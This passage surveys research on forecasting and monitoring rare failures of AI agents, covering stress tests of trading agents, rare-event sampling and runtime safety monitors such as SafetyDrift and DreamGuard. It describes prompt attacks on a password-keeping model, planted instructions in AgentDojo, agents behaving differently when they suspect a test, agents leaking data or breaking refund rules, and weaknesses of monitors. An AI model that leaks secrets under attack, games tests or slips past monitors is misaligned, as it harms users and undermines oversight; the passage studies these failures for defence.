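That dependence is a problem in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the Gumbel-tail method on real users' prompts labelled toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show that this can happen when the tail curves upwards, or when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test but appears later. No forecaster can reliably correct for the missing kind if the common prompts carry no information about it.

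They therefore trained the models to make their worst scores easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They blocked adjustments that would make a task riskier, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one experiment without this safeguard, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

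One test was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. This experiment scored only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply, so a model could have appeared safer by leaking the password later in the reply. In a separate check on larger models, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies each from the original model and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

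The other main experiment covered whole trajectories, though very simple ones. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. After a statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the training and 26 for ordinary training.

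The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested them only on new tasks of the kinds used in training. The training sets included the strong attacks and the grids with traps, so the method can't prepare an agent for a danger that nobody has thought to include in the training set.

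## Stress-testing the agent in worsened scenarios

Ordinary test runs seldom include an event that would ruin an agent, so testers have to add one. This kind of stress test can show within days how the agent behaves in a market crash or after a supplier goes bankrupt. Otherwise, the agent might first face such an event with real money at stake.

### How to run the test

The tester first defines ruin as a condition a program can check, such as a forced sale by a lender, cash below zero or the loss of the last copy of a database. The tester then chooses what to disturb.

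| What the tester disturbs | Example | Exposure that may grow |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Shares fall 20% in a day | Leverage, because the agent's capital shrinks |
| Demand | Customers buy half as much for three months | Bills that the agent can no longer cover |
| Information | A news feed carries a false report | Concentration in whatever the report favours |
| Tools | A payment goes through but returns an error | Duplicate orders |
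| The agent's picture of its own state | An account summary leaves out one holding | The missing holding, if the agent buys it again |

Tools can also fail by giving wrong results. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) replaces a tool the agent needs with a corrupted one, and the agent has to notice the problem and finish the task another way.

The tester then chooses the size of the disturbance. Testing several sizes, such as price falls of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, reveals more than testing one, because an agent that handles a small fall sensibly may behave differently in a large one.

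For each size of disturbance, the agent runs several times from the same starting state, both with and without the disturbance. A single pair of runs proves little, because a language model can make different decisions from the same start. If the scenario also contains random events, such as customer arrivals, the same events should occur with and without the disturbance. Otherwise, a difference caused by chance could be mistaken for an effect of the disturbance.

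Finally, the tester compares the agent's exposure as well as the outcome. Suppose demand at a shop doubles for a month, and the shop's agent ends with $60,000 in cash instead of $40,000, but has also signed $90,000 of orders that it can't cancel, instead of $20,000. A return to normal demand could then ruin the shop, even though the agent seems to have done well judging by cash alone. The tester would have missed this risk by trying only bad news.

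### Historical, invented and reverse tests

A historical stress test replays a real event, so nobody can dismiss it as impossible, but a language model may remember the event. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three models a false report from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account. When the report named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold its shares in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the report said "the President" instead, the same model sold in 96% of decisions. Changing names and dates is therefore a useful precaution in any historical test.

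An invented test uses an event that has not happened, such as the closure of a port that all of a shop's suppliers ship through. Testers can use the exposure record to come up with such events, because it shows what the agent's positions have in common.

A reverse stress test starts from ruin and looks for the smallest shock that causes it. The agent in the thirty-order example holds $300,000 of shares and owes $200,000, and ruin here means a forced sale. If the agent's equity must be at least 25% of the value of its shares, a price fall of 11.1% leads to a forced sale if the agent does nothing.

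But suppose the agent tends to buy when prices dip. After a fall of 3%, its shares are worth $291,000, and it borrows another $50,000 to buy more. It now holds $341,000 of shares and owes $250,000. The lender will force a sale when the holdings drop to $333,333, which takes a further fall of only 2.2%. The total fall needed is 5.2%, less than half the fall calculated from the original position.

A tester who didn't know about this habit could find the limit by repeatedly halving the range. A fall of 16% is more than enough to cause ruin, so the tester tries 8% first. The agent fails, so the tester tries 4%, which it survives. It then fails at 6%, survives 5% and fails at 5.5%. After five tests, the tester knows that the limit is between 5% and 5.5%. With a real agent, the tester would run each test several times and look for the size of fall at which, for example, a tenth of the runs fail.

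This search assumes that a larger shock is always worse, which may not be true of an agent. If prices drop 7% at once, the agent may buy nothing and so survive a larger fall than the gradual one that ruined it. Testing both sudden and gradual falls of many sizes would reveal such cases.

The smallest shock also depends on what the tester varies. If the lender raises the required share from 25% to one third, the original position triggers a forced sale without a fall in price. This change and a 5.2% fall in price have no common scale, so someone has to judge which is more likely.

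### Corrupting one part of a trading agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested trading agents by disturbing one component at a time. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large American companies, using recorded prices from one October. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The table shows the adaptive agent's results.

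| What the researchers changed | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest position, as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Added true news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Added news, some of it false | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Reversed cues in its instructions | 0.9% | 8.1% | Almost 100% |
| Added false trades to its stored history | 1.9% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Reported one of its holdings as zero | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |

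The largest position doubled when the agent received only true news, and was slightly smaller than that when some of the news was false. The extra concentration therefore came from having news at all, not from false information, as Yan and colleagues conclude. False news did lower the return, from 11.6% to 5.3%. Without the run on true news, it would have been easy to blame false news for both effects.

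The agent earned a higher return and its portfolio became more concentrated when it received true news, and again when the researchers hid one of its holdings. The hidden holding appeared to be zero at every step, so the agent kept buying more of that share. A test that compared only returns would have classed both changes as improvements.

The procedural agent lost 61% of its money in a similar test. The researchers made its account always show a holding that it could sell, and it kept selling. Because the system allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), the agent owed more and more shares as prices rose. Its positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital. Each sale brought in cash, so its reported cash balance rose throughout, and a monitor that tracked only cash would have shown a growing reserve.

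In another test, the adaptive agent received false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60% and recovering the next day. It spent 78% of its cash during the false crash and sold everything in the recovery. A day later, its stated holdings still included nine Apple shares, and it did nothing. Comparing those holdings with the broker's record would have revealed the error immediately.

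These results come from a single month of a mostly rising market, and the simulation charged no trading fees. Yan and colleagues give one figure for each condition, without a range for repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They also give no true-news result to support their claim that false news barely affected the procedural agent. That agent earned 5.8% with false news, but the undisturbed version earned only about 1% in their other tests. The large changes in position size are more convincing than the differences in return, particularly where the researchers can explain step by step how the position grew.

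### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena studied what happens when many agents react to the same event. They first rated 15 published designs for trading agents against criteria they call FARSIGHT. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and in one popular design a decision takes more than four minutes. Seven of the designs have published code, but none of that code enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model, where the model could not override it. One paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are both missing from its code.

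The published programs can't send orders to a broker either, so the missing limits become dangerous only when someone connects a program to a real account. They are also academic designs, and commercial services may have their own limits.

Next, Wang and Saxena asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in 36 market situations. When the situation included an unconfirmed headline about an investigation into the company, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it had already lost money on the shares.

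The researchers then put agents that followed these patterns into a simulated market for one share with a true value of $100. Other traders bought when the price was below that value and sold when it was above. The researchers tested a false headline, a large sale by an outside trader and a bigger sale modelled on the American flash crash of 2010. They repeated each setting 50 times, using the same random price movements for every setting. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's pattern.

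| Setting | False headline | Large sale | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents act only on confirmed headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits on positions and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

No agent in this market had borrowed money, and each held only about $30,000 of shares. Together they held 120,000 shares, as many as the outside trader sold over ten minutes in the "large sale" scenario, when the price fell 2.6%. After the headline, most of the agents sold everything within four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy. A stress test of one agent would not have revealed this danger, but a combined exposure record would have shown that 400 agents held the same share and used the same model and news source.

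Checking headlines helps only when a headline causes the trouble, but the hard limits and the freeze also work when the agents are reacting to prices. The limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and the freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. Both take effect without waiting for the language model. When Wang and Saxena changed the 3% limit to sell the agent's shares instead of stopping its trading, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

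Accurate news also caused harm here, as it did for the single agent in *TradeTrap*. When the share's true value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value.

The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. In the main setting, every agent decided once every four minutes, and 400 agents crashed the market in all the runs with the false headline. When the time between decisions varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed it in only 13% of runs, while 600 agents did so in 97%. Crashing a deeper market, with more buyers, also takes more agents. The simulation is good evidence of how a crash can happen, but not of how many agents it would take on a real exchange.

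### From a test failure to a natural frequency

A stress test may show that an agent fails when its main supplier goes bankrupt, but not how often the agent will fail in normal use. If the tester knows how common such bankruptcies are, importance sampling can estimate that failure rate. The tester makes bankruptcies more common in the test and gives each run a weight, which is the run's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

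Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt in 1% of normal runs. The tester carries out 200 runs and makes it go bankrupt in half of them. Each run with a bankruptcy gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each run without one gets 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the agent fails in 30 of the 100 runs with a bankruptcy and in none of the others, the estimate is

30 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.3%.

In the test, 15% of the runs failed, which is fifty times the natural rate. With 200 normal runs instead, there would have been a 55% chance of seeing no failures.

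The method becomes unreliable when a few runs have very large weights. If the agent had also failed in one run without a bankruptcy, the estimate would have risen from 0.3% to 1.3%.

Long runs make this worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a delivery is late on 1% of days, and the tester raises this to 10% for 50 days. A run with no late deliveries has a weight of 1.1^50, or about 117. Such runs make up 60% of runs in normal operation but only one in 194 test runs. If failures also occur when every delivery is on time, a short test will probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low. Raising the rate for only five of the 50 days would keep every weight below 1.7.

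An agent can also cause a rare failure through its own random choices, without an outside shock. To study such failures, researchers alter the language model so that it makes the bad choice more often, then weight each answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the altered one. Angell and colleagues did this by shifting a model's internal activity towards harmful answers. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from plain sampling. In one version, the altered model generated only the first part of each answer and the original model generated the rest, which limits the weights in the same way as disturbing only five days.

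Yang and colleagues trained the altered model instead. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%. After training, 128 answers were usually enough to get within a factor of about 15. But the training took 38,400 answers for each kind of event. If each answer were an agent run costing $2,000, like a season of KellyBench, training for one kind of event would cost about $77 million.

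### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another approach divides the path to ruin into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has been reached. For the agent with borrowed money, the stages could be coming within 20%, 10% and 5% of a forced sale, and then the sale itself. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage goes on to the next, the probability of a forced sale is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The tester estimates the probability of each stage separately by starting new runs from the states in which earlier runs reached the previous stage.

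Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring a one-in-100,000 probability to within 10% takes about ten million samples with plain sampling, but about 100,000 when researchers split the event into five stages.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a version that keeps the number of runs constant. It pauses all the unfinished answers from time to time, copies those that seem to be heading for the rare event, and drops some of the others at random. Applied to an agent, it could work like this:

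1. The tester starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01.
2. Halfway through, two of them are close to a forced sale. The tester makes 25 copies of each, and every copy gets a weight of 0.0004, so that together they still have a weight of 0.02.
3. The tester cuts the other 98 runs to 50, and each now has a weight of 0.0196.
4. All 100 runs continue to the end. If ten of the copies end in a forced sale and none of the other runs do, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

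Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, however badly the tester chooses which runs to copy. A bad choice only makes individual estimates less precise. The method leaves the language model unchanged, so testers don't have to compare the probabilities of two models.

Both versions need a score for how close an unfinished run is to failure. For an agent that trades or spends money, the exposure record already contains one, such as the distance to a forced sale or the months of cash left. Other failures are harder to score. Yang and colleagues point out that it may be clear whether an agent has deleted important data, even if there is no natural measure of how close it came to doing so. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made score with one learned from examples of failures. The score that worked best for misread digits worked less well for attempts to make a chatbot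 break its safety rules, so a score may not carry over from one kind of failure to another.

For language models, researchers have so far developed these methods mainly on single answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes the field as concerned with harmful outputs for individual queries. Yang and colleagues had agents in mind but tested texts of at most 50 tokens from two small models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a very small model that writes children's stories produced ones that were hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried that paper's method on events rarer than about one in 100,000 and found none.

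An agent run is much longer than these texts and involves tools and other people. Splitting also requires a simulator that can save a run halfway and continue it several times from that point. This is possible in a simulated shop or market, but not with real customers. For now, the most practical way to use these methods on agents is probably the simplest one, which is to change the odds of one or two outside events and leave the agent unchanged.

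### What a stress test can miss

A tester who searches hard for a scenario that ruins the agent will often find one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A reverse test might show that an agent fails if prices fall 6%, its lender tightens the rules and its news feed stops, all on the same day. Without an estimate of how likely that combination is, the company can't tell whether to redesign the agent or accept the risk. The result is still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, or for setting a limit that blocks the position involved in the failure.

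Simulators also leave things out. *TradeTrap* replayed recorded prices, so the agent's trades couldn't change them. This is reasonable for an agent with $5,000, but an agent with $500 million would push prices down as it sold. Wang and Saxena's simulated market reacts to sales, but it contains only one stock and lasts an hour, so it can't show whether an agent would build up a dangerous position over months.

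The scenarios are also limited by what their writers think of. People who believe a certain supplier is reliable are unlikely to test what happens when it fails, and they probably also let the agent depend on it. Asking someone outside the team to write some of the scenarios can help. Reverse tests can also help, because the team starts with a loss and has to work out what could cause it.

A language model may also pick up signs that a scenario is a test. If it does, a good result in the stress test is weaker evidence of how the agent would behave in a real situation.

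An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or it may take risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks the money is imaginary. Suspicion can also distort the comparison between disturbed and undisturbed runs. A 40% crash on an otherwise quiet day looks more like a test than an ordinary week does, so the agent may be more suspicious in the disturbed runs, which matter most.

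A tester can make the scenario more believable by starting from a real account and its history, and by introducing the shock gradually. The tester can also use the exposure record to check whether the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If it usually holds 60% of its capital in shares in deployment but only 20% in the undisturbed test runs, its caution in the simulated crash doesn't show what it would do in a real one. If the two figures match, the test is more credible, although the agent may still become suspicious once the crash begins.

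## Warning of failure from an unfinished run

A stress test takes place before the agent starts its real work. Once the agent is working, a monitor must estimate how the rest of the trajectory will go from the first part alone. One useful estimate is the probability that the agent will fail within the next few steps. An operator can use it to decide how soon to act, which a warning that failure will come at some point doesn't allow.

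### From a run to a probability

*SafetyDrift*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori, is the simplest design to follow step by step. After each action, their program updates three facts about the run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, on a scale from none through public, internal and sensitive data to passwords and other credentials
- the most powerful tool it has used so far, on a scale from reading files through writing files and running code to using the network
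- whether it can undo its latest action fully, partly or not at all.

The values of the first two facts can only rise during a run. The three facts have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible combinations of values, which twelve rules sort into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent might read customer records, save a summary to a file and email it to a client. The first two actions put the run at the mild level. The email is a violation because it combines sensitive data, network use and an action that the agent can't undo. The rules are crude, because they also count a violation if an agent looks something up online, reads customer records and then permanently deletes a file, even though it has sent nothing to anyone.

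Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted how often runs moved from each level to each other level in one step. A run at the mild level stayed there 74% of the time, rose to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to violated 13% of the time. The method models runs as a Markov chain, which assumes that the next level depends only on the present one.

A smaller table with invented numbers shows how to get from one step to several.

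| Level now | Low at the next step | High at the next step | Violated at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| High | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Violated | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A run at the low level can reach a violation in two steps only by going to high and then to violated, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A run at the high level has a 30% chance in the first step and, if it survives, another 30% in the second, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% in total. These two results give the chance for a low run within three steps. After one step it is still low with probability 80% or high with probability 20%, and two steps remain, so the chance is

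0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 51% = 15%.

To do this for any number of steps *h*, the program treats the table as a matrix *P* and computes *P*^*h*. The entry in the row for the current level and the column for "violated" is the chance of a violation within *h* steps.

| Steps ahead | Chance of violation from low | Chance of violation from high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 6% | 51% |
| 3 | 15% | 66% |
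| 5 | 35% | 83% |

The program can calculate these values in advance, so during the run the monitor only has to look up a value and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate table for each of four kinds of task, because the risks differed so much. In research and communication tasks, a run at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. From any level, the chance was between 56% and 67% in data handling and below 5% in system administration and code debugging.

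The data came from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, across 40 simulated tasks, with 72 of the runs kept for testing. The monitor flagged 94.7% of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the 34 safe ones. On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation, in runs that averaged about eight steps. The language models that judged single steps caught little more than half of the violations in the same runs.

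### A rule that never watches the run

The totals for the four kinds of task suggest a much simpler explanation for this success.

| Kind of task | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| All | 357 | 186 | 171 |

A rule that flags all communication and data-handling tasks before they start, and no other tasks, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). It would perform about as well as the monitor and raise the alarm earlier, even though it ignores everything the agent does.

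Dhodapkar and Pishori do not make this comparison, which covers all 357 runs, while the monitor's results come from the 72 test runs. But they chose the test runs to preserve the proportions of each kind of task and each outcome. A fifth of the totals for the two risky kinds of task is 36 violations and 4 safe runs. If the test set contained that many of each, the rule would have caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs, the same as the monitor.

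The paper does not rule out this explanation. The researchers compared the monitor with a keyword search and language-model judges, none of which used the task category as a signal. They also measured how removing each of the three facts in turn affected forecasts of the next level, but they did not test the monitor without the task category or report its results for each category.

Two of their findings fit the simple explanation. Letting the model use the previous level as well as the present one raised its accuracy in predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not change the monitor's detection or false alarm rates. They also found the best trade-off at thresholds of 40% to 50%. With a five-step forecast, such a threshold flags data-handling runs at every level and technical runs at none, which is nearly the same as flagging by task.

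The monitor may still be useful for timing, because it usually raises an alarm when the run reaches the mild level, a few steps before the violation. But to show that it can tell dangerous runs from safe ones, it would have to do so within one kind of task. The communication tasks can't be used to test this, since all 100 runs ended in a violation. Only data handling has a real mix of safe and dangerous runs, with 20 safe ones.

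### Why every agent "eventually" violates

Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how they set up the chain. A run can only stay at its level or rise, and it can never leave the "violated" level. Since every other level has some route to a violation, a run that continues forever must eventually reach one. In the small example, a run at the high level avoids a violation for *n* steps with probability 0.7^*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

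The chain has no level for a run that finishes safely. Suppose the agent in the small example has a 10% chance of finishing its task at each step, which lowers its chance of staying at the same level by 10 percentage points. A run can then leave the high level only through a violation, with a 30% chance at each step, or by finishing, with a 10% chance, so 75% of runs at that level end in a violation. A run at the low level reaches the high level two times out of three, so its chance of ending in a violation is two thirds of 75%, or 50%.

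In the experiment, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and that what matters is the chance of a violation within the task's expected length.

### Five other designs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *DreamGuard* (Lin and colleagues) also predict unsafe behaviour. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) and *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predict whether the agent will fail its task.

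| Monitor | Input | Output | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | Answers to yes-or-no questions about the situation | Chance of never reaching an unsafe state | Warned 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before driving violations, without false alarms |
| DreamGuard | Task instruction, history and proposed action | Pass, hold or block | Stepped in before the hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with 3.7% false alarms |
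| TRACES | Internal states of a second model that reads the run | Chance that the whole run will be unsafe | Flagged 32% to 62% of unsafe runs before they ended |
| TRACER | Word probabilities, repetition, and mismatches between messages and replies | Risk score dominated by the worst steps | Scored a failed run above a successful one 67% to 81% of the time |
| PrefixGuard | A structured record of each action and its result | Chance of failure within a chosen number of steps | Caught 56% to 93% of failed runs with a false alarm budget of 10% |

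The results are not comparable with each other, because each group used different agents, tasks and definitions of failure.

### Predicting an unsafe act

ProbGuard is the method most similar to SafetyDrift. An expert writes yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the household robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and a program estimates from past runs how often the agent moves between states. ProbGuard then uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance that a random process satisfies a formal rule, to find the probability that the agent never reaches the unsafe combination. The monitor acts when that probability falls below a threshold.

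In tests with simulated household agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, it could stop the run or add a warning to the agent's instructions.

| Monitor acts when the chance of staying safe is below | Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 50% | Stops the run | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 90% | Stops the run | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 90% | Warns the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

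Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion, so the gap between the two reductions measures how selective the monitor is. Stopping at 90% cut unsafe runs by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Warning the agent cut unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%, so it was more selective.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation at a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. At 50%, it flagged three quarters of them. The 30% threshold was the only one with no false alarms, and there the warning in one scenario came a hundredth of a second before the violation.

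Each table was learned from only 30 runs. By the paper's own analysis, keeping the error in the driving probabilities below ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stricter guarantee for the household agents would take at least 530 runs.

DreamGuard replaces the hand-written levels with a neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. Before each action, it predicts the resulting state and calculates two scores, one for the risk that the action does damage immediately and one for the risk that it leads towards damage within the next few steps. In training, the second score has a target of 1 at the step just before the hazardous action, about 0.51 two steps before it and 0.26 three steps before it. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate risk is high. If weaker evidence has built up over several steps, it puts the action on hold,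 which interrupts the run without treating the action as certainly harmful.

Lin and colleagues trained this network on SafetyDrift's runs, and the table shows its result on other runs from the same collection. The network reads the task instruction, so it can also learn which kinds of task are dangerous. Its false alarm rate is 3.7%, compared with 11.7% from flagging by task. However, all the false alarm rates they report on these data are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test included 27 safe runs. If so, DreamGuard raised one false alarm, and flagging by task would have raised about three.

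Results on other data are a better guide. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions for the agent, but it also flagged 29.4% of the safe ones. On a third set of runs, it caught 77.2%, but it stepped in before the hazardous action came up in only 34.8%.

Lin and colleagues also let their monitor intervene while an agent based on GPT-5.1 was working. The agent handled 35 of 48 dangerous cases safely, compared with 9 without a monitor and 32 with the best competitor. It completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49 without a monitor.

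TRACES uses a second language model as an observer to read the run, and a small network tracks how the observer's internal activity changes from step to step. The method therefore doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's own model, which many companies keep closed. Each training run is labelled only as safe or unsafe as a whole. Training pushes the risk score down at every step of safe runs and up in unsafe runs, where the push is gentle at first and stronger towards the end.

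When Li and colleagues labelled every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, instead of using the gradual increase, the share of unsafe runs with an early alarm rose from 41% to 87% on one test. But the share of early alarms that were correct fell from 76% to 57%. About half of the runs in that test were unsafe, so random alarms would have been correct about half the time.

Even the better version, which recognised 92% to 97% of unsafe runs by the end, flagged many of them only after the agent had finished. It also transferred poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests. After training on SafetyDrift's runs, it flagged 16.2% of the unsafe runs in a collection of attacks on agents and 21.8% of the safe ones, which is worse than chance.

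### Predicting a failed task

Because a long conversation can go wrong in one or two places, TRACER gives each step four scores: how improbable the model's words were, how closely the agent repeated itself, how poorly a tool's reply matched the request, and how poorly the user's reply matched the agent's message. The step's risk is the highest of the four. To score the run, TRACER averages the risks of the worst steps, as CVaR averages the worst losses, and combines that average with the risk of the single worst step.

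For example, suppose that in a run of 20 steps, 18 have a risk of 0.1 and the other two have risks of 0.8 and 0.9. The average over all steps is 0.175, which looks harmless. The average of the worst tenth is 0.85 and the maximum is 0.9, so a score that weights these two values equally is 0.875.

Tayebati and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, TRACER flagged 97.3% of the failed shop tasks within the first fifth of the conversation. They report no false alarm rate, and there is reason to think it was high. On the shop tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one only 67.3% of the time. If the early scores separate failed runs from successful ones no better than that, any threshold that catches 97.3% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes.

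PrefixGuard learns only from each run's final outcome, so nobody has to mark where a run went wrong. In a failed run of 20 steps, for example, it can treat the last few steps as examples of "failure within three steps". A small network sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 types of event, and a second network turns the sequence of events into a probability of failure.

In one of its examples, an agent was helping a customer whose phone couldn't send picture messages. The agent repeated several repairs but left the phone on an outdated network setting. The monitor raised an alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20. Across four benchmarks, on average, the first alarm came with 15% to 39% of the run left. An older type of neural network caught 81% to 100% of the failures on three of the benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended.

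A monitor can rank risky moments well and still give few early warnings. In an earlier version of the work by Huang and colleagues, the monitor scored 0.900 out of 1 on web-browsing tasks for ranking moments before a failure above other moments. But with false alarms limited to about 10%, it gave early warning of only 0.7% of the failed runs. Many of those failures left no sign in the record until late in the run, so no monitor could have detected them from the record any earlier.

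Huang and colleagues have not measured how PrefixGuard performs on new tasks or new agents. If the same tasks appear in training and testing, a monitor can learn which tasks are hard, just as SafetyDrift's monitor may have learned which ones are dangerous. Comparing PrefixGuard with a rule that uses only each task's past failure rate would show how much watching the run improves its predictions.

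### Failure of the task and growth of exposure

An agent can complete its task and still do something dangerous. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of simulated customer service for a shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A perfect predictor of task failure would have raised no alarm for these 21. Failure can also be harmless, since an agent that fails to repair a phone has usually put nothing at risk.

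The agent with the thirty orders is succeeding by its own standard, because it buys what it intends to buy and every order goes through. TRACER and PrefixGuard look for confusion, repetition and patterns that preceded failed tasks, and this run may contain none of them.

SafetyDrift comes closer to tracking exposure, because its first two facts accumulate and show what the agent could leak. ProbGuard could go further, because its questions can be about anything in an exposure record, such as whether a price fall of less than 10% would force a sale. DreamGuard and TRACES could learn to recognise exposure if their training runs included cases where it led to harm. But none of these papers tested its monitor on leverage, concentration or financial commitments.

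Such a test would also face the difficulty that a table learned from runs in a calm market contains no forced sales, so it gives them a probability of zero. For household agents, ProbGuard avoids zeros by adding one to the count of every move that is possible in principle. If the agent has been in some state ten times and three moves are possible from it, a move that never happened gets a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%. This prevents the monitor from ruling out a disaster, but the figure comes from the counting rule and not from evidence about disasters.

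For a trading agent, a better approach is to learn the agent's habits from past runs and take the chance of a shock from elsewhere. Suppose past runs show that an agent with 25 orders goes on to 30 in 60% of cases and otherwise stops. Its lender forces a sale after a 20% fall in price at 25 orders and after an 11.1% fall at 30. If those falls have probabilities of 0.3% and 2% over the next month, the chance of a forced sale is

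0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.3%.

If the agent were certain to stop at 25 orders, the chance would be 0.3%, so most of the risk comes from orders it has not placed yet. The calculation assumes the agent doesn't react to the fall. An agent that buys when prices dip would face a higher risk, which a stress test could measure.

### Measuring needless refusal

A monitor that flags whole kinds of task will also stop harmless work, and the overall false alarm rate can hide this. On SafetyDrift's data, flagging by task has a low false alarm rate only because most of the safe runs were technical. It flags all 20 safe runs in data handling.

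The paired scenarios in *AURA-Eval* offer a stricter test. Each scenario stops a run just before a risky decision, and a model must choose the next action. A scenario has a safe path if at least one action would both carry out the request and avoid the danger. If no action would do both, the model has to do something other than what the user asked.

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch off the devices in a house, including a refrigerator and a security camera. If the user wants to save power and lets the agent choose which devices to switch off, it can switch off the lamps and the television, so it has no need to refuse. If the user insists on switching off everything at once, the agent can't both obey and keep the food cold, so refusing may be right.

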